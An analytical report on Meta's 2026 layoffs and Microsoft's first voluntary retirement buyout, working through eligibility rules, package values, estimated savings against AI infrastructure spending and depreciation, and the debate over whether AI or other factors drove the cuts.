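Axios described the cuts as a way to protect profit margins and reassure investors worried about AI spending. It reported that Meta's free cash flow was expected to fall 83% in 2026, but did not name the forecaster. That would leave about $7.4 billion, down from $43.6 billion in 2025. Meta could still pay for its infrastructure from its own cash, as Susan Li had forecast in January, but it would have little left for share buybacks, dividends or another rise in capex.

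## April to June 2026: Microsoft's first voluntary retirement offer

On the morning of 23 April, before Meta's memo reached the press, Microsoft offered several thousand of its US employees money to leave under what it called the Voluntary Retirement Program. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* (2026) describes the program as the first in the company's 51-year history. A person familiar with the planning, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), said only that Microsoft had never done buyouts on this scale.

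Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, wrote in her memo that she hoped to give long-serving employees "the choice to take that next step on their own terms". She wrote that she had never seen the company move with such urgency and that keeping up the pace would mean trusting managers and "simplifying to support everyone." In the passages quoted by Wagner and Ford and the Washington Examiner, she mentions neither AI nor saving money. Journalists made the connection with AI spending themselves. Janelle Gale, by contrast, told Meta's staff the same day that their company needed to offset other investments.

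The same memo also changed how Microsoft rewards employees. Managers would no longer have to tie an employee's share grant to their cash bonus, and would choose from five pay options at annual reviews instead of nine, according to HRD's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. The changes gave managers more freedom to reward strong performers.

### Age plus service

To qualify, an employee had to work in the United States at the level of senior director or below, and their age plus years at Microsoft had to total at least 70. The seniority limit was level 67 on Microsoft's internal scale, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*. Employees on sales incentive plans could not apply.

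HRD gives the example of a 52-year-old who has been at the company for 18 years:

52 + 18 = 70

A colleague of the same age with 17 years' service has a total of 69 and just misses qualifying. A year later the total would be 71, because age and service each go up by one. But Microsoft called this a one-time offer, and nobody knew in April that the company would make a much wider offer in October.

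Because the total rises by two a year, someone who joins at age *h* and stays will qualify after (70 − *h*) ÷ 2 years:

| Age on joining Microsoft | Years of service needed | Age on qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 24 | 46 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 50 | 10 | 60 |

Microsoft was therefore offering retirement to some employees two decades early. GeekWire reported that some eligible employees in their late 40s did not see this as a benefit. Hardly anyone younger could qualify, since a 40-year-old would have needed 30 years at the company.

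Bloomberg's source said that about 7% of the US workforce was eligible. Microsoft had 125,000 US employees in June 2025, which gives the figure in most reports:

7% × 125,000 = 8,750

Both numbers are rounded. If the true share was between 6.5% and 7.5%, the number of eligible employees could be from about 8,100 to 9,400. The 7% is a share of the US workforce only, although HRD's headline gives it as a share of the whole company. Just under 4% of Microsoft's 228,000 employees worldwide were eligible.

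The 8,750 looks very similar to Meta's 8,000 layoffs, but it counts people whom Microsoft invited to consider leaving, and most of them stayed.

### What the package was worth

Microsoft gave eligible employees the details on 7 May. The cash payment ranged from 8 to 39 weeks of base pay. Halverson's *Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare* reports that employees at level 64 or below would get one week's pay for every six months at the company, and those at levels 65 to 67, who are directors, would get two.

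At level 64 or below, the 52-year-old gets 36 weeks' pay, one week for each half-year worked. Employees in this group reach the 39-week maximum after nineteen and a half years. GeekWire gives 39 weeks as the top of the range for the whole programme, which a director would reach in less than ten years. By the formula alone, a director with 18 years' service would get 72 weeks.

Meta's severance formula would give someone with 18 years' service 52 weeks' pay, including pay for the notice period. That is more pay than Microsoft offered, even though Microsoft had to persuade people to give up jobs they could keep. Either Microsoft expected the rest of its package to help persuade them, or it was aiming mainly at people already inclined to leave.

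The offer also let employees and their families stay on Microsoft's medical, dental and vision plans for up to five years. Microsoft would pay the full cost for the first year, whereas Meta had promised to pay for 18 months. After the first year, Microsoft's former employees would pay standard COBRA rates. Coverage could end sooner for people who turned 65 and became eligible for Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

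The offer also covered shares. Microsoft promises many employees shares in advance and hands them over in instalments, each of which "vests" when it becomes the employee's property. Employees normally lose any unvested shares if they resign, which gives them a reason to stay. Under the programme, shares would continue to vest for six months after an employee left, or for 12 months if they had been at Microsoft for at least 24 years.

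Suppose an employee is due $160,000 in shares, in eight quarterly instalments of $20,000, and the share price doesn't change. If she resigns, she loses all of it. If she takes the buyout with six months of extra vesting, she keeps two instalments, worth $40,000, and loses $120,000. With 12 months, she keeps $80,000 and loses $80,000. Long-serving employees who met further age and service conditions would lose nothing, because all their eligible shares would go on vesting on the original schedule.

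Employees had about a month to decide, until 8 June, and those who accepted would work their last day on 1 July. Despite the programme's name, they did not have to retire and could take a job at a competitor. GeekWire found no apparent restriction on taking another job, and Halverson points out that Microsoft said in 2022 that it was removing non-compete clauses from its US contracts and would not enforce existing ones for most staff.

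### Why an employer pays people to leave

Buyouts like this are rare in the technology industry, where companies have relied on layoffs, stricter performance reviews and orders to return to the office, according to GeekWire. But Domenique Camacho Moran, an employment lawyer interviewed in *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026), considers buyouts an increasingly common alternative to layoffs.

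According to Moran, an employer planning a layoff has to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In a buyout, employees select themselves, so the employer does not have to justify choosing one person over another. The employer can also part on good terms with loyal workers who would find a layoff devastating. Some Microsoft employees and human-resources professionals praised the offer online as a more humane way to cut staff.

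She thinks buyouts are becoming popular because AI and financial pressure have led businesses to decide that they need fewer employees. The AI part of that explanation is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's eligibility rule. A company that wanted to remove jobs AI could do would presumably start with the people in those jobs, but Microsoft used age and length of service. A programmer and an accountant could leave on the same terms if each one's age and years of service added up to at least 70. Microsoft may still have hoped that AI would help the remaining staff cover for them, but the rule is not evidence that AI was already doing their work.

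Moran's comment about Microsoft's costs fits the rule better. Microsoft's employees "are doing jobs they need, maybe at prices that are too high," she told Munis. If long-serving employees earn more than newer ones at the same level, a company saves more for each veteran who leaves, and it could refill some of the jobs at lower pay. Microsoft had not said whether it would refill them, according to a report reposted on longform.social.

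On 29 April, chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that she expected headcount to fall in fiscal 2027, which suggests that Microsoft did not intend to replace everyone who left. She attributed the decline to changes meant to increase the company's "pace and agility". She also expected operating expenses to grow by a mid to high single-digit percentage, partly because of spending on AI computing, data and talent. Fewer employees and a bigger AI budget are what we would expect if Microsoft were cutting staff to help pay for AI, though Hood did not say that it was.

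### Who accepts

Microsoft could not choose who accepted, and the offer was worth the most to employees whom other companies wanted to hire, whom Microsoft might have preferred to keep. For example, an engineer who qualified for 36 weeks' pay and could find an equally good job within a month would come out about 32 weeks' pay ahead, before counting any shares she gave up. An engineer with the same offer who expected to search for a year would lose money by accepting.

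A buyout can also waste money on people who were about to leave anyway. If a 64-year-old had already planned to retire that autumn, Microsoft would be paying her to leave when she would soon have left without the payment.

Google tried to deal with this problem by saying plainly who should take its offer. When it offered buyouts to certain US teams in 2025, senior vice president Nick Fox told employees who were performing well and enjoying their work, "I really (really!) hope you don't take this!" He recommended the offer to people who were struggling to meet expectations or disagreed with the company's strategy. Coleman could hardly have written that to people she was thanking for spending decades "shaping Microsoft into what it is today". Selecting people by age and service is more polite than Fox's memo, but it doesn't separate strong performers from weak ones.

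It also concentrates the departures among people who know the oldest systems best. GeekWire reported warnings that Microsoft could lose experienced engineers and leaders who had built systems it still depended on. The timetable made this worse, because someone who accepted on the last possible day had just over three weeks to pass on what they knew, though their manager would have known since 7 May that they might go.

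An employee who wanted to stay had to weigh a guaranteed payment against an unknown chance of losing the job later. TechYes wrote in *Microsoft voluntary retirement offer rewards bonus stock changes* that the offer looked like a way to avoid a bigger round of layoffs before the new fiscal year, but Microsoft had not said whether more layoffs would follow. Microsoft announced layoffs on 6 July, less than a week after the employees who took the offer had left. Coleman told GeekWire that the buyouts had made that round smaller.

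### How many left, and what they cost

In a message to staff that day, *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman wrote that more than 30% of eligible employees had taken part. She confirmed to GeekWire that this meant about 30% of roughly 8,750 people, or some 2,600. In *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, Millward (2026) puts the number at around 3,000, which would be 34%. Both figures are consistent with "more than 30%", so the true number is probably between 2,600 and 3,000.

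Microsoft estimated the cost before it knew how many people would accept. On 29 April, Hood told investors to expect roughly $900 million in one-time costs in the quarter ending in June. About $550 million would fall under operating expenses and $350 million under cost of revenue, which covers delivering products and services, including data centres and customer support. GeekWire noted that the total was roughly equal to one day of Microsoft's revenue. It was about 2% of the more than $40 billion the company expected to spend on capex that quarter.

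Dividing the forecast by the number of leavers gives a rough cost per person:

$900 million ÷ 3,000 = $300,000

With 2,600 leavers, it would be about $346,000. These figures are upper estimates, because Microsoft (2026) reported "lower-than-expected expenses" for the programme on 29 July. It did not say how much lower, and we cannot work it out from the effect on profit. Microsoft told investors that several unexpected items had together added 27 cents to earnings per share, but these included a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in the AI company Anthropic, and severance and write-downs in its Xbox games business.

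The lower cost is a little puzzling, because Coleman told GeekWire that take-up had been in line with expectations. If so, each departure must have cost less on average than Microsoft had assumed, perhaps because the people who accepted had shorter service, lower salaries or fewer unvested shares. Employees with many unvested shares may have been more likely to stay. "In line" may also have been a loose description, and Microsoft may have forecast a few hundred more departures.

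The average is also a poor guide to what a typical leaver received in cash. On a hypothetical base salary of $200,000, 36 weeks' pay comes to about $138,000. If that person's package cost the average of $300,000, shares and health insurance would have to make up more than half of it. Directors with higher salaries and veterans who kept all their shares would pull the average up.

In its annual report, Microsoft counted 223,000 employees on 30 June 2026, including 121,000 in the United States. The total was 5,000 lower than a year earlier, but that drop excludes most of the employees who took the buyout, because their last day was due to be 1 July. Microsoft therefore planned to record the cost of the buyouts in fiscal 2026 and start saving the salaries on 2 July, the second day of fiscal 2027.

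## How much of the AI bill the job cuts could cover

Janelle Gale wrote on 23 April that the layoffs would help to "offset" Meta's other investments, but she did not say how much they would save. In a rough estimate based on Meta's accounts and a few assumptions, the savings look very small compared with the cash Meta planned to spend, but quite large compared with the effect of that spending on profit in the first year.

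### The spending forecasts

On the day of the memo, Meta's capex forecast for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion. On 29 April Meta (2026) raised both ends of the range by $10 billion, to $125 billion and $145 billion. It had spent $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta expected most of the increase to go on higher component prices, particularly for memory chips, and a smaller part on data centres that it would need in later years. In July it raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion.

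The press has reported Microsoft's spending forecast for calendar 2026 as both $190 billion and $175 billion. Amy Hood told investors on 29 April that Microsoft expected to invest roughly $190 billion over the calendar year, including about $25 billion because of higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the $190 billion as spending for "this year", which readers could easily take to mean the fiscal year ending in June.

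On 29 July she lowered the figure to about $175 billion because of an accounting change. Microsoft's investment plans were the same, but the company had decided to depreciate its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15. Accountants treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of a building's useful life, so with longer assumed lives, more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rentals, which it leaves out of its capex. The right figure for April is therefore $190 billion.

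### What Meta saves on a job

Suppose each job costs Meta $400,000 a year, and Meta saves that amount on the 8,000 people it lays off and the 6,000 roles it leaves unfilled:

14,000 × $400,000 = $5.6 billion a year

The yearly saving of $5.6 billion is about 4.5% of $125 billion, the midpoint of Meta's capex forecast on the day of the memo. It is about 11% of the $52.8 billion by which that midpoint exceeded capex in 2025. On 29 April, Meta raised the midpoint by $10 billion, almost twice the yearly saving. The saving is about 4% of the new midpoint and 9% of the new increase over 2025.

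The $400,000 is a guess, but Meta's accounts provide part of a better estimate. Share-based pay cost Meta $20.4 billion in 2025, or about $259,000 for each of its 78,865 employees. Its results do not show salaries, bonuses and benefits separately. If those cost another $200,000 per person, the average job costs Meta about $460,000 a year.

That figure is probably too high for the people Meta was about to lay off, because the average includes AI researchers with very large share awards. If a typical departing employee received half the average amount in shares, the job would cost about $330,000.

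Analysts' estimates from March imply a similar range. After Reuters reported that Meta might cut 20% of its staff, Bank of America estimated that the cut would save up to $8 billion a year and JPMorgan up to $6 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. AllMind's *Wall Street gets more bullish on Meta after layoffs report* gives Bank of America's range as $7 billion to $8 billion. *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein expected savings of $5 billion to $8 billion in 2027. A 20% cut would be about 16,000 jobs, so the estimates come to roughly $310,000 to $500,000 per job.

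All three assumed twice as many layoffs as Meta announced in April. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta AI Layoffs 2026* applied Bank of America's estimate of $7 billion to $8 billion to the 8,000 layoffs, which would mean Meta saved up to $1 million per layoff. Halving the estimates gives savings of up to $4 billion a year using Bank of America's or Bernstein's figures and up to $3 billion using JPMorgan's. None of the analysts could have accounted for the 6,000 open roles, because Meta had not yet announced it would close them.

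Those roles are the most doubtful part of the $5.6 billion, because closing them does not reduce Meta's existing wage bill, so the low case below counts only the layoffs. The percentages are based on $135 billion, the midpoint of Meta's 29 April forecast, which is $62.8 billion more than it spent in 2025.

| | Low case | $400,000 example | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs counted | 8,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
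| Yearly cost per job | $330,000 | $400,000 | $460,000 |
| Yearly saving | $2.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Share of 2026 capex | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Share of the rise over 2025 | 4% | 9% | 10% |

Different assumptions about pay would not change this result much. The job cuts would cover the rise in capex alone only if each of the 14,000 jobs cost Meta about $4.5 million a year.

### Shares, cash and tax

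Even these percentages overstate how much cash the job cuts free for data centres, because Meta pays its employees partly in shares, which take no cash out of its operations. If only the assumed $200,000 per job in cash pay and benefits counts, cutting 14,000 jobs adds $2.8 billion a year to free cash flow, or about 2% of the capex forecast. The 8,000 layoffs alone add $1.6 billion, or just over 1%.

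However, shares do cost Meta cash when employees owe tax on them. Employees generally receive their awards in instalments over four years, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), and they owe income tax on each instalment when it becomes theirs. Meta keeps back some of the shares and pays the tax for them in cash. It spent $18.4 billion on this in 2025, almost as much as the $20.4 billion it charged against profit for the shares themselves.

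The two amounts are so close partly because they depend on different share prices. Meta sets the accounting cost of an award using the price on the day it grants the shares, but the tax depends on the price when they vest. If the price doubles between those dates, the employee's taxable income from the award also doubles, while the accounting cost stays the same.

Meta records the tax payments as financing, so they do not reduce its free cash flow. They averaged about $233,000 per employee in 2025. When somebody leaves and loses unvested shares, Meta avoids the future tax payments on those shares, so the layoffs save more cash than they add to free cash flow. The extra saving depends on the share price and on what the person would have received. Leaving a role unfilled saves less of this tax, because a new recruit would not hold shares granted years earlier at a lower price.

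### Severance comes first

Meta will not get the full yearly savings until it has finished paying the people it laid off. Under its US severance formula, someone with four years at Meta receives 24 weeks of base pay. At an assumed base salary of $150,000, that is about $69,000 per person, or roughly $550 million for 8,000 people, not counting health insurance.

Meta's previous layoffs suggest a higher figure. In 2023 it cut around 10,000 jobs and recorded $1.17 billion in severance and other personnel costs. At the same cost per job, 8,000 layoffs would cost about $940 million.

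Either amount is a one-off cost. If a job costs $400,000 a year, Meta would recover $940 million less than four months after it stops paying the 8,000 people it laid off. But the 24 weeks in the example run from 20 May to 4 November, leaving only about eight weeks of salary to save in 2026. Savings on shares could start sooner, since many US employees would formally leave in July or August.

Bernstein's estimates show the same delay. Shmulik expected a 20% cut to save $2 billion to $4 billion in 2026, about half of what he expected in 2027. By that estimate, a cut half that size would save $1 billion to $2 billion in 2026. Roytburg does not report whether Shmulik had already subtracted severance. If he had not, severance could offset most of the $1 billion.

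### The same saving beside a year's depreciation

The comparison changes when we look at profit, because Meta depreciates its servers over several years. Its estimate for certain servers is 5.5 years. If it spent the whole $135 billion on such servers, they would reduce its profit by about $24.5 billion a year:

$135 billion ÷ 5.5 = $24.5 billion

The $5.6 billion saving in the example is 23% of that charge, compared with 11% in the low case and 26% in the high case. The same saving is only 4% of the purchase price, but almost half of the depreciation on the $62.8 billion rise in capex alone. The comparisons with depreciation can use the full cost of a job, since share-based pay reduces profit just as cash pay does.

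Meta would spend only part of the money on servers. If a third went on buildings that it depreciates over 25 years, the yearly charge would fall to about $18 billion, and $5.6 billion would cover 31% of it. Meta does not yet depreciate unfinished buildings, so the first year's charge would be lower still.

But the percentage is highest in the first year. If Meta goes on buying $135 billion of servers every year, it adds a new charge each time while it is still depreciating the earlier purchases. The saving from the job cuts stays the same:

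| Year of spending $135 billion | Depreciation on these purchases | Share covered by $5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.5 billion | 23% |
| 2 | $49.1 billion | 11% |
| 3 | $73.6 billion | 8% |
| 5 | $122.7 billion | 5% |
| 6 and later | $135 billion | 4% |

By the sixth year, the yearly depreciation charge equals yearly spending, so the saving covers only 4% of it, the same as its share of cash spending. Meta would have to keep cutting jobs to hold the share at 23%. The table is based on a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase and no growth in pay or server prices.

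Meta's depreciation was already rising quickly before most of the equipment it planned to buy in 2026 had arrived. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded $6.0 billion in depreciation and amortization, up from $3.9 billion a year earlier. The increase was $2.1 billion for the quarter, or $8.4 billion at an annual rate. The job cuts would offset two-thirds of that increase if they saved $5.6 billion, and just under a third in the low case of $2.6 billion.

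### What Li and Hood told investors

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, linked the layoffs to investment more directly than Gale had. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she mentioned the coming layoffs in her remarks on infrastructure spending. A leaner company, she said, would move faster "while also helping to offset the substantial investments we're making". This is good evidence for the funding explanation because it came from the finance chief speaking to investors, but she did not say how much Meta would save.

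Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked Li how much of the 10% cut came from efficiencies due to AI and how much from "the need to stay fit". She did not give a breakdown. She said AI tools were making engineers more productive and that Meta was inclined to use them to build more products than before. She then returned to the cost of infrastructure and the need to operate efficiently. She also said Meta did not know what its best size would be in the future.

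Meta's headcount had already fallen by about 1% during the quarter, to 77,986. Li said cuts in some parts of the company had outweighed hiring in infrastructure and in the teams that make money from Meta's apps. Total expenses still rose 35% from a year earlier, mainly because of infrastructure and employee pay. Li attributed the higher pay to technical recruits, particularly in AI.

Share-based pay alone was $6.0 billion in the quarter, 45% more than a year earlier, although Meta had only 1% more employees. At that rate, the $1.9 billion increase would come to about $7.5 billion over a full year, more than Meta would save on all 14,000 jobs in the $400,000 example. The savings could therefore all go towards higher pay for the remaining employees, leaving nothing for servers. Money is interchangeable, so nobody can trace the savings to AI researchers' shares or to a data centre. The newsletter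 Briefs (2026) was too definite when it reported that Meta would "redirect the savings" into its superintelligence lab and core business.

Li also disclosed that Meta's contractual commitments had risen by $107 billion in the quarter because of contracts for cloud computing and infrastructure. Saving that much at $5.6 billion a year would take about 19 years. The commitments run over several years, and some of the payments will appear as operating expenses rather than capex.

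Hood connected staffing with AI costs less directly. She forecast a smaller workforce for fiscal 2027 and said Microsoft already had fewer employees than a year earlier. Its operating expenses still grew 9% in the quarter, driven by spending on talent, data and AI computing for research and development.

Microsoft's buyout could have covered only a small share of its AI spending. If all of the roughly 8,750 eligible employees had accepted, and each job cost $400,000 a year, Microsoft would have saved $3.5 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the $190 billion in spending, and a seventh of the $25 billion that higher component prices were expected to add. About 3,000 employees eventually left, which at the same cost per job saves about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the spending, and Microsoft first had to pay for their buyout packages.

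The saving would also cover a larger share of Microsoft's spending if the cost were spread over several years. Hood said that about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest to assets that would last 15 years or more. If Microsoft divided the $190 billion in the same way and depreciated the processors over six years, the longest life it uses for computer equipment, the yearly charge would be about $25 billion. A saving of $1.2 billion would cover 5% of that.

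Hood expected Microsoft to recover its investment by selling computing power. Customers wanted more than Microsoft could supply, and she thought the shortage would last at least until the end of 2026. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, more than double the rate a year earlier. Satya Nadella told analysts that Microsoft's customers might have to take money for technology from other parts of the income statement, "like OpEx", which includes salaries. Meta's managers also had to decide whether to cut other costs to buy AI equipment.

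### What a few billion dollars can do

The funding explanation is much stronger if Meta was trying to protect its profit rather than raise cash for data centres. In January Meta told investors that its operating income in 2026 would be higher than the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025, despite much higher infrastructure costs. It repeated the forecast on 29 April. Meta cannot avoid depreciation on servers it has already bought, but pay is one of the few large costs it can reduce within months.

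Meta forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for the year and spent $33.4 billion in the first quarter, which left an average of $43 billion to $45 billion for each remaining quarter. At the midpoint of that forecast, Meta would need about $249 billion in revenue, 24% more than in 2025, to match its 2025 operating income. Saving $5.6 billion would add a little over two percentage points to its profit margin on that revenue.

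Bank of America thought Meta had to make the cuts to reach its 2026 operating income target, according to Asianet Newsable. JPMorgan calculated that the cuts could add $2 to its 2027 earnings forecast of $31.50 a share. Both banks were assuming a 20% cut. The smaller cut that Meta announced could add only $1 billion to $2 billion to 2026 profit, based on Bernstein's figures, and severance would offset a good part of that. It could help Meta meet its 2026 target only if the result was very close. The cuts would help more in 2027, when a full year of lower payroll costs would help offset a full year of depreciation on the servers Meta bought in 2026.

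Meta kept its expense forecast at $162 billion to $169 billion after announcing the layoffs. The January forecast may already have reflected them, since executives were planning a smaller workforce that month. Meta may also have expected to spend the savings elsewhere, or the net savings in 2026 may have been too small to change a range $7 billion wide.

Meta's free cash flow was $12.4 billion in the first quarter, but it could fall close to zero for the full year. If Meta's operations kept generating cash at the first-quarter rate, they would produce about $129 billion in 2026. After capex, Meta would have $4 billion left at the low end of its new spending range and be $16 billion short at the high end. An extra $2.8 billion a year could determine whether free cash flow was positive or negative, but the job cuts would provide only a fraction of that before December.

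Meta had much larger sources of cash than the job cuts. It held $81.2 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. It had borrowed $29.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and stopped buying back its own shares, after spending $26.2 billion on them earlier that year. A year without buybacks frees more than nine times the $2.8 billion that 14,000 job cuts would add to free cash flow.

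## April and May 2026: the argument over whether AI caused the cuts

Zuckerberg first spoke directly to employees about the layoffs on 30 April, a week after the memo. Paul (2026), in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blames layoffs on capital spending*, reported that Zuckerberg blamed the cost of AI infrastructure and denied that AI tools were the reason. Outsiders were already arguing about both points. Some suspected that AI was an excuse, while others thought it let Meta and Microsoft manage with fewer people. Before Meta's layoff day on 20 May, they did not know which jobs would go, so they relied mainly on headcounts, share prices and executives' remarks.

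### Where "AI washing" comes from

The sceptics' favourite term, "AI-washing", was already in use by February. In *AI layoffs or 'AI-washing'?*, a short TechCrunch item, Ha (2026) defines it as citing AI for layoffs that may have had other causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic. Ha took the term from a New York Times article of 1 February. Oppkey, a site that offers programming courses, gives that article's headline as "Did A.I. take your job? Or was your employer 'A.I.-washing'?"

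Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase later that month. Fortune quotes him as saying that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though he also said AI was displacing some workers. Fortune (2026) later named him among the people who coined the term, but the New York Times headline came first.

Neither Meta's nor Microsoft's April memo blamed AI, so the charge, taken strictly, does not fit them. In the University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter saw a pattern of companies "evoking AI without outright blaming it". They include the payments company Block, an odd example because Jack Dorsey had openly linked its layoffs to AI. The looser charge, that executives leave journalists to make the connection to AI, is harder to disprove, because a critic can treat both a mention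 of AI and silence about it as evidence.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, thinks companies use AI to explain away lower revenue and profit margins after misjudging consumers' caution or geopolitical tensions. She was talking about companies in general, and her explanation does not fit Meta or Microsoft. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue was 33% higher than a year earlier, and its operating margin was 41%. Microsoft's revenue was 18% higher, and its operating margin was 46%.

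In May, Guiry asked in *Is ‘AI-washing’ the new trend nobody wants to call out?* whether AI was the cause of Meta's cuts in Ireland. Meta had told the Irish government that it planned to cut up to 20% of its staff there, or roughly 350 of the 1,800 people in Dublin. That was about twice the global rate. Neither better AI tools nor higher AI spending explains the difference by itself. It presumably depends on which jobs Meta had put in Dublin.

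### Too many people hired after 2020

Many sceptics thought the companies were still correcting their pandemic hiring. Outlook Business, relaying a CNBC report, gave this as a reason for the cuts alongside AI spending. Channel Insider's *Is AI Driving Tech Layoffs or Masking Deeper Cuts?* reports that Meta grew by nearly 40,000 employees, or over 80%, in the two years to 2022.

Meta had already reversed about half of that growth by the end of 2023, and then started hiring again. Cutting 8,000 jobs would leave it with about 70,000 people and undo about three-quarters of its growth since the end of 2023. If Meta was overstaffed in 2026, its hiring in 2024 and 2025 is a better explanation than its hiring during the pandemic.

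Meta's revenue per employee also rose from about $1.35 million in 2022 to $2.55 million in 2025. This makes Meta a much less obvious case of overstaffing than it was in 2022, though it doesn't prove that everybody was busy, since Meta can sell more advertising without hiring many more people. Meta also had about 6,000 open roles until April, so its managers evidently thought some teams were too small.

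The over-hiring argument has a different problem at Microsoft, where hardly any pandemic recruits could have taken the buyout. Someone who joined in 2021 had about five years' service in 2026 and needed to be about 65 to qualify. Microsoft could still have wanted a smaller workforce because it had hired too many people in 2021, but it offered the buyout mainly to people who had joined much earlier.

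Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the broadest claim. On a podcast in March, before either announcement, he said every large company was overstaffed by at least 25%, and many by 75%. He said AI had become "the silver bullet excuse". By his lowest figure, Meta would have had to cut a fifth of its staff to eliminate the excess, twice what it announced. And if every large company is always overstaffed, overstaffing alone doesn't explain why Meta made these cuts in 2026 rather than 2024.

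Andreessen also argued that AI could not have caused the cuts because "until December", as Fortune quotes him, it had not been good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. This argument works well for layoffs in 2025 but less well for Meta's, which executives began planning in January 2026. By his dating, they could have seen a month of much better tools and decided to bet on them.

### Layoffs before AI agents were useful

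Both companies had cut staff repeatedly between 2022 and 2025 for reasons other than AI. Seth Robinson of CompTIA, an IT trade group, makes a similar point about the whole industry in an Investor's Business Daily article, which appears in the comments under the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026). He says tech hiring has been weak since 2023, when few companies were ready to use AI tools. He thinks higher interest rates fit the timing better, although he accepts that AI is "part of the mix".

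Interest rates do not explain Meta's decisions very well. The company was hiring again in 2024, when rates were still high, and in 2026 it had plenty of cash.

Meta and Microsoft had laid people off for ordinary reasons before, so the 2026 cuts alone are not evidence that AI had replaced anybody. But the companies may have had different reasons this time. The Next Web calls Meta's earlier cuts "defensive" and the new ones "offensive". Meta's revenue fell 1% in 2022, whereas analysts expected it to grow 25% in 2026, so the reason Zuckerberg gave for the first layoffs no longer applied and he needed a different one.

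The tools had also changed. Satya Nadella told analysts on 29 April that Excel's AI agent mode "kind of didn't work until it started working", when a better model arrived. That supports those who doubt that AI caused Microsoft's older layoffs, but it also makes those layoffs a poor guide to what the company might do in 2026.

### What the executives said and denied

The April memos mentioned efficiency, urgency and investment but not automation, so sceptics could fairly ask why anyone was blaming automation for the cuts. Zuckerberg gave them stronger evidence on 30 April, when he told employees that Meta had "two major cost centers", computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. He said Meta therefore had to "take down the size of the company somewhat".

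He then said that getting employees to use AI tools and work more efficiently was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", and that the cuts had nothing to do with Meta's reorganisation into "AI native" teams or its work on agents that could do office tasks. He qualified this almost immediately, adding that "we'll see how all this stuff trends."

He had reason to put it this way, since telling employees that agents were about to replace them would have made them angrier. According to Paul, they were already furious about the layoffs and about Meta's plan to train agents on their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and some had criticised him openly on the internal forum. The day before, he had given investors a different impression, saying that one or two people were building in a week what had previously taken dozens of people months, and that Meta was "streamlining our teams so they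 aren't bigger than they need to be".

The Next Web suggested that the productivity gains were still too small to affect staffing, or that Zuckerberg was choosing his words more carefully for employees than for investors, and said both could be true. A third possibility is that the gains were real and Meta intended to use them to build more products, as Susan Li had told investors. In that case, Zuckerberg could have been truthful with both employees and investors. The Project OT documents, which contradict his claim that the cuts and the reorganisation were unrelated, did not become public until August.

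Microsoft's executives did not connect the buyout with automation, even indirectly. Amy Hood attributed the falling headcount to "pace and agility". Business Today (2026) reports that she also sent employees a memo before the earnings call about smaller, more focused teams with clearer responsibilities and more accountability for results. None of these aims is specific to AI. Small (2026), in *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement*, writes that Microsoft "claims smaller teams can accomplish more with AI tools", but gives no quotation or source. The public evidence that AI was replacing people was therefore much weaker at Microsoft than at Meta.

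### AI as a reason investors like

Riemer and Peter suggest that companies may cite AI to lift their share price. Block's shares jumped more than 20% after it announced in February that it would cut 40% of its workforce, citing AI. But Block published its quarterly results at the same time, so the layoffs may not explain the whole jump. When the image-sharing company Pinterest announced AI-related layoffs in January, its shares slumped, and analysts at RBC Capital said Wall Street saw the cuts as a sign of a coming revenue shortfall.

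Meta's shares, by contrast, slipped on 23 April, and Microsoft's fell nearly 4%, according to Small. After Meta raised its capital spending forecast on 29 April, its shares lost another 9% in after-hours trading. Executives might still have hoped that mentioning AI would bring a better reaction, but Meta had good reason to think it could please investors without doing so, because its shares had risen sharply in 2023 after Zuckerberg promised a "year of efficiency".

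Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, suggests that executives are partly imitating one another. "They are doing it because the others are doing it," she told Investor's Business Daily, adding that they want to seem aggressive about AI. Imitation would explain why so many companies cut jobs within a few months of each other, but so would the arrival of better AI tools or rising prices for memory chips, which affected all of them at once.

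If Meta was hiding bad planning, the most likely example is the metaverse. Riemer and Peter note that Meta said in March it would close Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform, and ask whether Meta was "repackaging earlier failures" as productivity gains. They say they did not know which jobs Meta was cutting. Fortune (2026) reports that Reality Labs, the division responsible for Horizon Worlds, made an operating loss of $4.03 billion in the first quarter. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, estimated that Meta's layoffs would save about $3 billion in a year.

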